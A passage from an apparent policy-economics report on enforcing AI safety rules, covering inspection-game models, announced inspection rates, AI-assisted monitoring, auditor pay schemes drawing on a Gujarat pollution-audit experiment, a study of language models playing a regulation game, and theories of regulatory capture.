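The public benefits greatly from the announcement. If an untested release does an expected harm of 50, as in the earlier example, the announcement prevents an average harm of 10 per release and adds only 0.03 to the cost of inspection. The agency, however, goes from breaking even in the mixed equilibrium to spending 0.63 per release (0.21 × 3) without catching anybody. An agency that gains only from successful cases would therefore be worse off. It gains from announcing the rate only if it values preventing a breach for its own sake, at more than 3.15 in this example (0.63 divided by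 the old breach rate of 0.2).

Even an agency that values prevention will find it hard to keep its promise to inspect. Once every firm complies, each inspection costs 3 and finds nothing. The finance ministry sees a programme that hasn't found a violation in years, and the inspectors have other work to do. Skipping the next inspection saves 3 and does no immediate harm, since the firm has already run its tests. The firm can foresee this too. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem of time inconsistency, applied to the decision to inspect instead of the later decision to punish.

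Repetition can make the agency's promise to inspect credible. Suppose there is one release a year, the agency loses 10 from any breach, and firms would return permanently to the mixed equilibrium if they saw it skip an inspection that the lot had called for. Skipping saves 3 now. From the next year on, the agency would lose an average of 2 a year from breaches (0.2 × 10) instead of spending 0.63 on inspections, a net loss of 1.37 a year. It keeps its promise if δ/(1 − δ) × 1.37 ≥ 3, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.69.

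That calculation assumes that firms can see when the agency skips an inspection. A firm with one release a year has a 31 per cent chance of going five years without an inspection even if the agency keeps its word (0.79⁵), so it can learn little from its own experience. If the agency publishes totals for all developers, and they make 50 releases a year between them, firms can much more easily notice a fall from ten or eleven inspections to five. Holding the lottery in public would help more. Von Stengel's inspector uses what he calls a roulette wheel, a device whose probabilities the other side can verify. There are also several ways to bind the agency in advance, such as having a legislature take the choice of rate away from it.

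### When the agency has only a few inspections

Many agencies have a team that can manage a fixed number of large inspections, say two a year, rather than paying for each one separately. They have to decide when to use them. Von Stengel studies this problem with m inspections over n periods. The firm may breach several times and can count the inspector's visits. An inspection uncovers a breach only if both happen in the same period. The game ends when a breach is discovered, on the assumption that a known offender will face much closer supervision.

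The game is recursive, meaning that after each period the players face a smaller version of the same game. If the agency inspects and the firm has complied, n − 1 periods and m − 1 inspections remain. If the agency stays at home, it still has m inspections for n − 1 periods. Solving the small games first gives the inspection rate for the larger ones. Let φ be the firm's net loss from a discovered breach divided by its gain from an undiscovered one. In the running case that is 80/20 = 4. Define

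s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) φ^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to m

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i periods out of n. The agency should inspect in the current period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m).

If a firm has one release each quarter and the agency has one inspection for the year, the formula gives a 1/8 probability of inspection in the first quarter. If the agency still has its inspection, the probability rises to 1/7 in the second quarter, 1/6 in the third and 1 in the fourth. At the start of the year, the chance of an inspection is therefore 1/8 for each of the first three quarters and 5/8 for the last. The agency tends to save its inspection for late in the year because a firm that has already been inspected can breach safely in every remaining quarter.

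A firm that breaches whenever it has an interest in doing so can expect the following gains over the year.

| Inspections available | Firm's expected gain from breaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 |

The first inspection removes most of the firm's incentive to break the rules, and a second removes most of the rest. Inspecting in all four quarters would add almost no further deterrence. A small team can therefore deter much rule-breaking as long as the firm can't predict its visits and the penalty is several times what the firm gains from a violation.

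The agency can't know how many breaches it has already missed, but its best plan doesn't depend on that number. Von Stengel proves that this is true only if the penalty is proportional to what the firm would have gained from the breach. If the fine were the same for breaches of very different value, the agency would need information it doesn't have.

Leadership also helps here, but it doesn't prevent every breach. If the agency commits to these probabilities, the firm complies as long as an inspection remains and then breaches in every later quarter. With one inspection a year, the firm breaches 0.75 times on average. If the agency minds a discovered breach half as much as an undiscovered one, committing cuts its expected loss from about 34 to 15. The practical lesson, which goes slightly beyond the model, is that an agency should not let firms learn when its inspection budget has run out.

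### What the inspector has to find

So far, inspecting a guilty firm has always proved the breach. Kolokoltsov and colleagues add a probability, λ, that such an inspection succeeds. In the notation used here, the firm is indifferent when the agency inspects at a rate of g/(λF), and the agency is indifferent when the firm breaches at a rate of c/(λB). A lower λ therefore means that the agency has to inspect more often to deter the firm and that each inspection is less worthwhile. The p in Becker's condition is the inspection rate multiplied by λ, provided the agency punishes every breach it proves.

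Both λ and c depend on what the rule requires. For a compute rule, the inspector only has to establish how much calculation a training run used. Large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so the data centre, which may belong to another company, has bills and usage records. An inspector can compare these with the firm's declaration without understanding the model. A firm might still split a run between sites, or dispute which calculations count towards the total, so λ is below 1.

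Under a testing rule, checking that the logs show eight weeks of tests is fairly cheap, but checking that the tests were serious costs more, because a firm can use easy questions, stop when the results look good or give the job to people who don't know how to make the model misbehave. The inspector needs experts and access to the model, and may have to repeat some of the tests. Even then, a poor result could reflect an honest disagreement about method, and that possibility also makes the case more expensive to bring and raises k.

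Reporting rules are different again, because the inspector is looking for a missing report. A firm that has had no accident and a firm that has hidden one both send in nothing. Unless an employee, a customer or a victim comes forward, the inspector has to search internal messages and incident records without knowing what to look for. Once someone comes forward, the case may be the easiest of all to prove, since the agency needs to establish only two dates.

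An invented example shows how much this matters. F stays at 100 and B at 15, and hiding an accident is worth only 5 to the firm.

| Rule | g | c | λ | Inspection rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Testing | 20 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reporting | 5 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The reporting row applies to cases where the agency already suspects an accident. If it inspected at random, most visits would be to firms with nothing to report, and it would soon give up. If a good channel for informants raised λ to 0.5, the breach rate would fall from 0.89 to 0.27 and the agency would need to inspect only one suspected case in ten. For a testing rule, the cheapest improvement is probably to make firms keep dated logs and a copy of the model they tested, which both lowers c and raises λ.

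The best way for the agency to divide its inspectors also depends on how detection improves with effort. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector watching two parties. If each extra day adds less to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should spread the days over both parties. If each extra day adds more, the inspector should pick one party at random and spend all the days there. Checking compute records probably fits the first case, because a quick look at the bills catches crude violations. Safety tests may fit the second, because two days at a developer may be barely enough to set up the equipment.

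### Inspecting in order to learn

An inspection may be worth more than the breach it uncovers, because it also helps the agency decide where to look next. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models this motive. The world switches at random between a high-risk state and a low-risk one, and the inspector can't directly observe which it is in. Opportunities for violations arise only in the high-risk state, as they might while a new accounting loophole or piece of attack software is circulating. Catching a violation proves that the state is high-risk, finding nothing makes the inspector more confident that it is low-risk, and not inspecting provides no information.

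Che and colleagues compare three inspectors. The first ignores past data and relies on the long-run average risk. The second updates its estimate after every inspection but inspects only if the current risk justifies the cost. The third also counts the value of what it will learn. In the long run, the second does no better than the first, because it stops inspecting as soon as the risk seems low and so doesn't notice when the risk rises again. The third never stops completely, even when the risk looks low.

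Potential violators know that this inspector values information and is eager to inspect, so they commit fewer violations. Its curiosity works as a commitment to inspect, without any law to enforce it. A higher penalty also reduces violations under this inspector, whereas under the other two it leaves them unchanged, as Tsebelis argued, because the inspector responds by inspecting less often.

The benefit disappears if violators can see the same detection record as the inspector, because they can adjust their behaviour to the inspector's current estimate of the risk. This conflicts slightly with the advice to publish inspection figures. An agency can probably resolve the conflict by publishing yearly totals, which show that it inspects as often as it promised, and withholding the findings it uses to decide where to inspect next.

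This may be of limited help with AI developers. In the model, the population is large, and each person seldom gets an opportunity to break the rules and ignores how his choice affects later monitoring. A big AI company knows its own inspection history, can hire people from its rivals and would certainly consider how a breach today affects its supervision next year.

### Using AI to monitor firms

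If c is the obstacle, software that reads filings and logs seems like the natural solution, and other regulators already use it. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS 2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency is trying out automated ways to choose which sites to inspect.

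Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, show why a modest investment in such tools may achieve little. In their model, a firm that has been caught and sanctioned can pay to redesign its conduct, so that the harm continues in a form the regulator has to detect afresh. When sanctions are capped, the firm either complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognizes it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. Investing in better monitoring makes a firm that would have kept redesigning stop when caught, but only if the investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, it may give the regulator more work without changing the total harm.

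A simplified example with invented figures shows where the threshold comes from. A firm earns 2 a week from a breach, the sanction is 10 and a redesign costs 6. If the agency takes T weeks to recognize each version, a redesign brings in 2T and costs 16, including the sanction, so the firm keeps redesigning as long as T is above 8. The original breach needs no redesign, so it is profitable as long as T is above 5. If new software cuts T from 20 weeks to 10, the agency handles twice as many cases a year, but the firm is still in breach every week. Cutting T to 7 would end the redesigns, and cutting it to 4 would also prevent the original breach.

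The firm can use AI too. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign from 6 to 2, the agency has to recognize each version within 6 weeks instead of 8. In Jin and colleagues' model, cheaper redesign also raises the investment the regulator needs to make.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies this reasoning to competition law, where firms can change their pricing software and keep prices just as high. It distinguishes detecting a known pattern from recognizing a new one, and argues that whether enforcement works depends on how quickly the regulator recognizes new patterns. Redesign seems less of a danger for a compute rule, because the amount of compute is the same however the firm describes it. It is more of a danger for a testing rule, because a firm caught using one kind of superficial test can switch to another.

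Jin and colleagues find that when people must review every case the software flags and the agency has few reviewers, the rate of false alarms matters as much as how intensively the agency looks for violations. Suppose a system scans 1,000 records, 20 of which contain breaches. It flags 90 per cent of the records with breaches and 5 per cent of those without, for a total of 67 flags, 18 of them correct. Reviewers with time for 30 files will find about eight breaches if they pick flagged files at random. If the system flagged every breach, with the same rate of false alarms, they would find about nine. If it instead cut false alarms to 1 per cent, it would flag only 28 files, so the reviewers could read them all and find all 18 flagged breaches.

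## Paying agencies and auditors so that they enforce

The agency's benefit from a sanction, b, has so far been fixed, but a legislature can try to raise b by changing how it pays the agency. The legislature can also have private auditors do the inspections, and then has to decide how to pay them.

### A regulator with no reason to enforce

The model by Alalawi and colleagues has three groups of players. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to comply, and regulators decide whether to enforce. In each round, one user, one developer and one regulator interact and receive these payoffs.

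| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | The shares of users who trust, developers who comply and regulators who enforce | Change over time |
| b_U | A user's benefit from a safe system | 4 |
| ε | The fraction of b_U that remains if the system is unsafe (negative if it does net harm) | Varies |
| b_P | A developer's benefit when a user adopts its system | 4 |
| c_P | The extra cost of developing safely | 0.5 |
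| u | The punishment for a breach | 1.5 |
| b_R | The regulator's funding, which arrives only when users adopt | 4 |
| c_R | The cost of enforcing | 0.5 or 5 |
| v | The regulator's cost of punishing a developer | 0.5 |

A regulator that enforces always pays c_R. It also pays v if the developer is in breach and a user has adopted the system, which happens with probability x(1 − y). The funding b_R arrives whether the regulator enforces or not, so it cancels out. The regulator's gain from enforcing is therefore

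−c_R − x(1 − y)v

which is negative whatever the users and developers do. The punishment u does not appear in it. A developer's gain from complying is −c_P + uxz, so with these values it complies if xz is above one third, which is Becker's condition in other symbols. But z falls to zero because enforcement never pays, and then no punishment is large enough. If unsafe AI is still slightly useful, everyone ends up adopting it. If it does net harm, nobody adopts any AI.

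### Paying by result

The obvious remedy is a reward for catching developers in breach, which Alalawi and colleagues call b_fo. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

With c_R and v at 0.5, a reward of 3 and every user adopting, this equals −0.5 + 2.5(1 − y). Enforcement then pays only while more than 20 per cent of developers are in breach. A reward of 10 lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent, but no reward brings it to zero, because a regulator cannot earn a bounty where everyone complies. (The threshold is the cost of looking divided by the net gain from a catch, as in the inspection game.)

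In some of the simulations, enforcement and breaches rise and fall in a cycle, as in Polyak and Zdyrski's model of drug companies. From other starting points, users never begin to trust, so there are no bounties to earn and enforcement never starts. For harmful AI, Alalawi and colleagues also say that a state is stable if all users adopt, all developers comply and no regulator enforces. This looks like a mistake, because by their own formula a developer in that state gains c_P by breaking the rule.

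The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), proposed paying enforcers by result, for instance by letting private enforcers keep the fines of the offenders they convict. William Landes and Richard Posner replied in 1975 that this could produce too much enforcement. Becker had favoured high fines as a way to save on enforcement, but if enforcers keep the fines, high fines attract more enforcers.

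This danger does not appear in the inspection game because every breach in it is deliberate, so breaches become rarer as inspections increase. In practice, some breaches are honest mistakes. Suppose that 4 per cent of test logs contain an error that counts as a breach, however often inspectors come. An inspector who keeps a fine of 100 earns 4 on average from an inspection that costs 3, and so inspects every release. If each inspection delays a release at a cost of 20 to the firm, as in the earlier example, developers lose an average of 500 for every error found. With a fine of 200, inspecting every release would be profitable even if only 2 per cent of logs contained an error.

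A bounty can therefore lead enforcers to inspect too often where mistakes are common and too rarely where firms have learned to comply. It also gives them no reason to prevent a breach that they could profit from punishing later.

### Users who trust only proven regulators

The alternative that Alalawi and colleagues propose is to make the regulator's income depend on its reputation. Users can see whether a regulator enforces, and they adopt a system only if it does. They call this conditional trust. A lax regulator now loses its funding, so b_R no longer cancels out, and the gain from enforcing is

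−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

When every user is willing to adopt on these terms and every developer complies, this comes to b_R − c_R, or 3.5 with cheap enforcement. The regulator therefore keeps enforcing even with no breaches to find and no bounty, an incentive that was missing from the inspection game. With full compliance, the regulator gains from enforcing as long as more than one user in eight (0.5/4) is willing to adopt.

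If enforcement costs 5, the same calculation gives −1 and the regulator stops enforcing. A bounty of 3 would make enforcement worthwhile only while more than 40 per cent of developers were in breach. In the simulations at this cost, large bounties produce a cycle between enforcement and breach if unsafe AI is still somewhat useful. If unsafe AI does net harm, neither trust nor enforcement appears. Users may also adopt less AI than before, because they now reject unsafe systems that were of some use to them. A cost this high is plausible, because testing the most advanced models takes expensive hardware and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Alalawi and colleagues therefore advise governments to build their own testing capacity and to subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

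The result depends on several assumptions that a real agency may not meet. One is that the regulator's funding rises and falls with the use of AI. An agency with a fixed budget from general taxation receives b_R whatever users think of the agency, so b_R cancels out as before. A levy on AI sales would bring the agency closer to the model but would also give it a financial interest in those sales, which is a problem if users don't check how well it enforces.

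Users must also be able to tell one regulator from another. The simulations contain 100 regulators. If users could judge only the group's average, a single regulator that stopped enforcing would save 0.5 and lose about a hundredth of its funding, or 0.04, so every regulator would stop enforcing.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that there is a population of regulators, which learn by copying others that earn more. This could describe private audit firms, and perhaps national agencies that watch each other, but a country usually has one agency for a given rule. That agency has no other domestic agency to copy, and dissatisfied users cannot switch to products that a stricter agency supervises. Comparing b_R with c_R can still guide a single agency that foresees how users will react. But that reaction may take years, so an official who expects to leave soon will give it little weight.

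Even where the assumptions hold, conditional trust may not get started. If no user trusts, a regulator that begins to enforce pays c_R and receives nothing. If no regulator enforces, a user who is willing to trust also gains nothing. So one Nash equilibrium of the game is that no user trusts, no developer complies and no regulator enforces. If c_R is low, another is that they all do.

### Language models playing the game

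Two language models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, ended up at different equilibria in the same game. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had three copies of each model play the user, the developer and the regulator. The prompts contained the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' game-theoretic model, and the players could not communicate.

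In single-round games, conditional trust made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant, even at an enforcement cost of 5, where the formula predicts that regulators will give up enforcing. The Mistral Large players, by contrast, mostly trusted, complied and enforced under ordinary trust, but mostly did none of these under conditional trust, even when the enforcement cost was low. Buscemi and colleagues read this as a sign that the model is very sensitive to changes in the payoffs, but the bad equilibrium also predicts this behavior.

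Buscemi and colleagues then had the same three players meet for ten rounds. When GPT-4o played, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less as the rounds passed, and users showed little trust throughout. When Mistral Large played, cooperation fell at first and later recovered. In another test, they gave one player at a time a personality, such as making the regulator strict or the user risk-averse. With conditional trust, most of these games ended without trust, compliance or enforcement.

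These results are weak evidence of how officials would behave. The choice of language model changed the outcome more than the theory can explain, and Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models' choices partly reflected attitudes to regulation in their training text. The experiment is more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to use language models for advice on enforcement, since two models given the same payoffs could recommend opposite policies.

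### Who tells the users

Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators enforce. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators who can find this out. A commentator who investigates pays c_I and gets the answer right. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation by b_I and a wrong one damages it by c_w, so investigating pays if

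c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w)

If an uninformed guess is wrong half the time and b_I and c_w are both 1, an investigation has to cost less than 1. When commentators investigate regulators, a state in which everyone trusts, complies and enforces is stable if the investigation's cost meets this condition, the regulator's funding exceeds its cost of enforcing, and the punishment exceeds the developer's cost of safety. If enforcing costs more than the regulator's funding, for example 5 against 4, full compliance breaks down even if commentators always report the truth.

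Commentators can also investigate developers directly. In that version of the model, users avoid unsafe products without help from a regulator, developers comply to keep their customers, and regulators stop enforcing. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) remove the regulator and examine how accurate the reports must be. If all users follow an outlet that identifies a developer's conduct correctly with probability q, a safe developer sells to a share q of them and an unsafe one to a share 1 − q. A developer therefore does better by being safe when (2q − 1) times the benefit from a sale is larger than the cost of safety. If the benefit is 4 and safety costs 0.5, the outlet has to be right more than 56 per cent of the time. If safety costs 2, it has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time, and if safety costs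 more than 4, even perfect reporting is not enough.

Press scrutiny has changed what AI companies do. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that after the news site Vox investigated contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses. A former employee can show a contract to a reporter, but superficial safety tests are harder to recognize from outside, so q is probably lower for them.

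Users also have to stay attentive. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always check, some never check, and some check until they have seen enough good behaviour, then only occasionally. The model represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty. Simulated populations settle into one of three patterns: nobody adopts, everybody adopts unsafe systems, or everybody adopts safe ones. The safe pattern requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and a cost of checking low enough that users check at least occasionally.

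Conditional trust has a weakness. When all developers are safe, a user who never checks does better than one who always does, by exactly the effort that checking takes. Careful users therefore tend to stop checking, for the same reason that an inspector stops inspecting when firms comply. Bashir and colleagues recommend keeping that effort low. The agency could, for example, publish a short notice showing when it last inspected a developer and what it did about any breach.

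### Making inaction expensive

A regulator might also enforce because it would suffer for doing nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, build this into a model of AI companies that produce either true or false information. The regulator's gain from regulating is

B_g + D_g + xyR₂ − C₃

where B_g is its benefit from supervising, D_g its loss if it does not regulate, R₂ an extra return when users adopt true information, and C₃ its cost. In this formula x is the share of companies producing true information and y the share of users who adopt it. The gain rises with compliance, which is the reverse of a bounty. In the simulation where everyone ends up behaving well, the values are 6, 5, 4 and 10, so at full compliance the regulator gains 15 − 10 = 5 by continuing to regulate.

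The result depends on D_g staying the same even when no misinformation is left. Li and colleagues describe D_g as the damage from misinformation and the public distrust that follows, which should shrink as companies improve. If all users adopted, and both B_g and D_g shrank in proportion to 1 − x, the share of companies still producing falsehoods, the gain would be 11(1 − x) + 4x − 10. The regulator would then act only while at least six in seven companies were producing falsehoods.

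The loss works as it does in the model only if the agency suffers it whenever it fails to inspect, whether or not a breach later comes to light. An audit office could cause such a loss by publishing how many inspections the law required and how many took place. A scandal after an accident also causes a loss, but only once the harm is done, and an agency that has seen no accident for years may expect to escape it.

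Li and colleagues also find that the regulator tends not to act as its own cost rises. Raising R₂ did not help in their runs, because few companies produced true information and few users adopted it, so the regulator seldom received R₂.

### Auditors who lose their fee for missing a breach

Governments can hand some enforcement to private auditors, and the models with many regulators fit such a market better than they fit a single agency. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies how to pay these auditors. In its model, an auditor chooses whether to be thorough, which costs it 1 unit more than being superficial. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a superficial one never does. Companies know which kind they face before they decide how safely to develop AI, but the government cannot tell them apart.

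Bova et al. compare a bounty for each unsafe company caught with a "vigilant incentive", a fee that every auditor receives but loses if it misses an unsafe company. With a bounty or fee of 1.2, auditors earn the following.

| Payment and companies' behaviour | Thorough auditor | Superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty; companies comply only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant fee; companies comply only under a thorough auditor | 0.2 | 0 |
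| Bounty; companies always breach | −0.28 | 0 |
| Vigilant fee; companies always breach | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a thorough auditor deters companies from breaking the rules and so has no breaches to catch. The vigilant fee pays the auditor for that deterrence. The fee has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 here, and would have to be higher if superficial auditors sometimes caught a breach by luck. In the simulations, bounties leave auditors superficial and companies unsafe in the cases that matter most, where companies prefer to take risks and society would rather they didn't. Vigilant fees make many, but not all, auditors thorough in those cases. Adding a bounty to the fee weakens the fee's effect.

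In the last row of the table, companies breach whatever the auditor does, and even a thorough auditor misses so many breaches that the work doesn't pay. A fee above about 2.8 would make it pay, but Bova et al. find that much higher fees also encourage thorough audits where the risks are low, and these audits slow down useful development. They call this overregulation, and it is hard to avoid because a government usually has to set the fee before it knows how dangerous a new technology is.

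A vigilant fee also works only if the government discovers the breaches that auditors miss, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only a fraction d of them, a superficial auditor would keep its fee the rest of the time, and the fee would have to exceed 1/d for thorough auditing to be more profitable. If the government discovered one missed breach in five, for example, the fee would have to exceed 5 instead of 1. Private auditors therefore don't remove the need for a competent public agency, as Bova et al. acknowledge.

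The standard simulation has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Reducing the number of auditors to about ten made no difference, but reducing the number of companies to about ten weakened the benefit. Since only a few companies develop the most advanced models, the simulation with fewer companies is more relevant.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from outside AI. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board for two years to test a different arrangement. Two industrial regions had 473 plants that were required to have a private audit, and the researchers randomly assigned half of those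 in each region to the new arrangement.

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed fee that covered the work and a modest profit |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A technical agency repeated readings without warning, with a 20 per cent chance |
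| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay depended on accuracy in the second year |

Under the ordinary terms, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Duflo and colleagues compared the auditors' reports with independent readings and found that 29 per cent of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than proper measurements would have cost at most of them, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

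The new terms made a false report of compliance 80 per cent less likely. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Some auditors worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more truthfully where the experimental terms applied. This makes it unlikely that the new terms had simply attracted more honest people. It also counts against relying on professional standards alone, since false reporting had persisted under Gujarat's existing rules. Those rules required qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and let an audit firm serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor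 that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

Becker and Stigler (1974) also argued that well-paid enforcers are less corrupt if someone supervises them, because they lose more if dismissed. This argument fits these results better than their case for bounties does, since the experiment paid auditors above the market rate and used repeat readings to supervise them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may have reported honestly because they had more to lose, but they tested all four changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They have some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that linking pay to accuracy had a separate effect.

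The experiment also depended on the regulator acting on what it learned. The board penalised plants surprisingly often when it had evidence of a violation, although it had come to treat the ordinary audit reports as useless and barely reviewed them. In the running case, the agency's net gain from a sanction is −3, so it would still drop the case even if a more honest audit documented the violation better.

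An AI regulator could copy most of the design, but the small number of developers would make it harder to apply. If a Gujarat audit team falsified the reports of all 15 of its plants, and each plant had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat reading, the team would have a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one check. An AI auditor with two clients and the same rate of checks would have a 36 per cent chance, so the regulator would have to repeat a much larger share of audits or impose a much larger loss on an auditor it caught. Random assignment would also be difficult if only three or four firms could do the work and each had sold other services to the developers.

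The technical agency in Gujarat could return to the same chimney or drain within a couple of weeks. But an AI developer may update its model in that time, and a second team could then get a different result even if the first auditor reported honestly. A repeat audit would need the exact version that the first auditor tested, along with the same questions and settings.

### Audit terms in state bills

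The bills SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California bring outside auditors into AI regulation. The evidence from Gujarat suggests checking, in any such bill, who chooses the auditor, who pays, whether anyone repeats part of the work, and what an auditor loses by missing or hiding a breach.

The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. Enrolment is useful because an agency needs a list of auditors before it can assign them at random, and it can remove auditors from that list. But auditors in Gujarat misreported even though they were certified and could lose their certification. Public complaints are a weak substitute for repeat audits because outsiders don't see the test logs. Most useful complaints would have to come from people inside the audit firm or the developer.

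The main thing to check in SB 315 is whether a developer can meet the audit duty by hiring an auditor of its choice at a price the two of them agree. That arrangement failed in Gujarat. Rules against shareholdings or consultancy work would not fix it, because the audit fee itself gives the auditor a reason to please the client. The developer could instead pay a fixed charge into a fund, from which the state would pay an auditor that the state had picked. The state could hold back part of the fee until it had repeated a sample of the tests, and keep that part if the auditor had missed a breach. This would combine the central pool from Gujarat with the vigilant fee that Bova et al. propose.

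## Checking whether the industry has captured the enforcer

An auditor paid by the developer has an obvious reason to overlook a breach. The developer doesn't pay a public inspector, but it can still offer him a job, make his work easier or recommend him to a minister. Suppose b has risen to 33, as in the inspection example, so that the agency gains 15 from punishing a proven breach. The agency as a whole then has a reason to punish, but the penalty still depends on the inspector who finds the evidence, the manager who reads his report and the politicians above them. The industry can try to influence any of these people.

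### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) defines regulation as captured if the rules, or the way officials apply them, consistently serve the industry at the public's expense, and if the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar test. A bad policy that arose without industry influence is not capture, and neither is industry influence that does the public no harm.

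In the original running case, the agency lets a proven breach go because b − k − L is −3. This could happen without capture. The agency may have too few lawyers, which makes k high. It may believe that punishing the firm would disrupt hospitals and do more harm than the skipped tests did, in which case L measures a real loss to the public. Or its experts may think the required tests are useless, and independent experts may agree. The agency would be captured if the industry had raised L or lowered b, for example by getting a friendly minister to threaten the agency's budget, and the public was worse off as a result.

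The reason a regulator fails to punish matters because it determines the remedy. An understaffed agency needs money for lawyers, but in a captured agency, superiors would drop the cases those lawyers prepared. The two can look alike from outside because companies escape punishment either way. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, and said that technology companies had broken some rules for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

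### Why a few firms can outbid the public

The modern theory of capture goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it is run mainly for their benefit. Stigler's explanation is that voters have little reason to learn about most policies. Suppose lax enforcement is worth $20 million to each of five AI developers and costs each of 100 million citizens an expected $2.50. The public loses $250 million, more than the $100 million the developers gain. But each developer would pay lobbyists to protect its $20 million, while few citizens would spend an afternoon trying to save $2.50. A politician who refuses the developers therefore gains determined opponents and few votes.

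Stigler also conjectures that more concentrated industries can put more resources into politics, because each firm finds it harder to leave the political work to others. If so, the developers of advanced AI, who are few and rich, would be unusually effective lobbyists, at least where they want the same thing.

His evidence supports a more modest claim than his thesis. He studied the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect if states were simply protecting their roads. Together these three factors explain about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He describes a second test, on when states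 began to license various occupations, as not robust.

Later writers have softened the claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour large firms, because they can bear its fixed costs more easily than small ones. His examples include drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010. A captured AI regulator might therefore hold start-ups to every detail of a testing rule while giving the largest developers more time to comply.

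Groups outside the AI industry could also capture the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because many groups could lobby it. Professional bodies, for instance, might demand that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their members' work. The paper adds that capture can happen without corruption.

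### The legislature, the agency and the firm

Stigler says little about how an industry gets its way inside an agency. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, model this with a firm, Congress and an agency. The firm supplies something the public must have, and only the firm knows whether it is efficient. Congress pays the firm but has no time to investigate it. The agency does investigate, and sometimes finds proof of whether the firm is efficient. It can hide this proof from Congress but cannot invent any.

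Suppose an efficient firm can do the job for 80 and an inefficient one needs 100. Without proof that a firm is efficient, Congress has to offer 100 to be sure of getting the service, and an efficient firm keeps the extra 20. With proof, Congress would pay an efficient firm only 80. The agency's silence is therefore worth 20 to an efficient firm and nothing to an inefficient one.

The firm can pay for this silence in several ways. Laffont and Tirole list bribes, later jobs, personal friendships, campaign money for politicians with power over the agency, and simply refraining from criticising the agency in public. All of these are wasteful, because bribes risk prosecution and most officials would rather have money than its value in dinners. Let the firm spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something worth one dollar. If the agency receives s₁ for delivering the proof and s₀ for reporting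 that it found nothing, the arrangement is collusion-proof when

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

where Φ is the firm's gain from silence. The left side is what the firm would have to spend to make up the income that the agency loses by keeping quiet. If λ is 1 and Φ is 20, the agency needs to earn at least 10 for delivering the proof. Congress then pays 90 for the service instead of 100.

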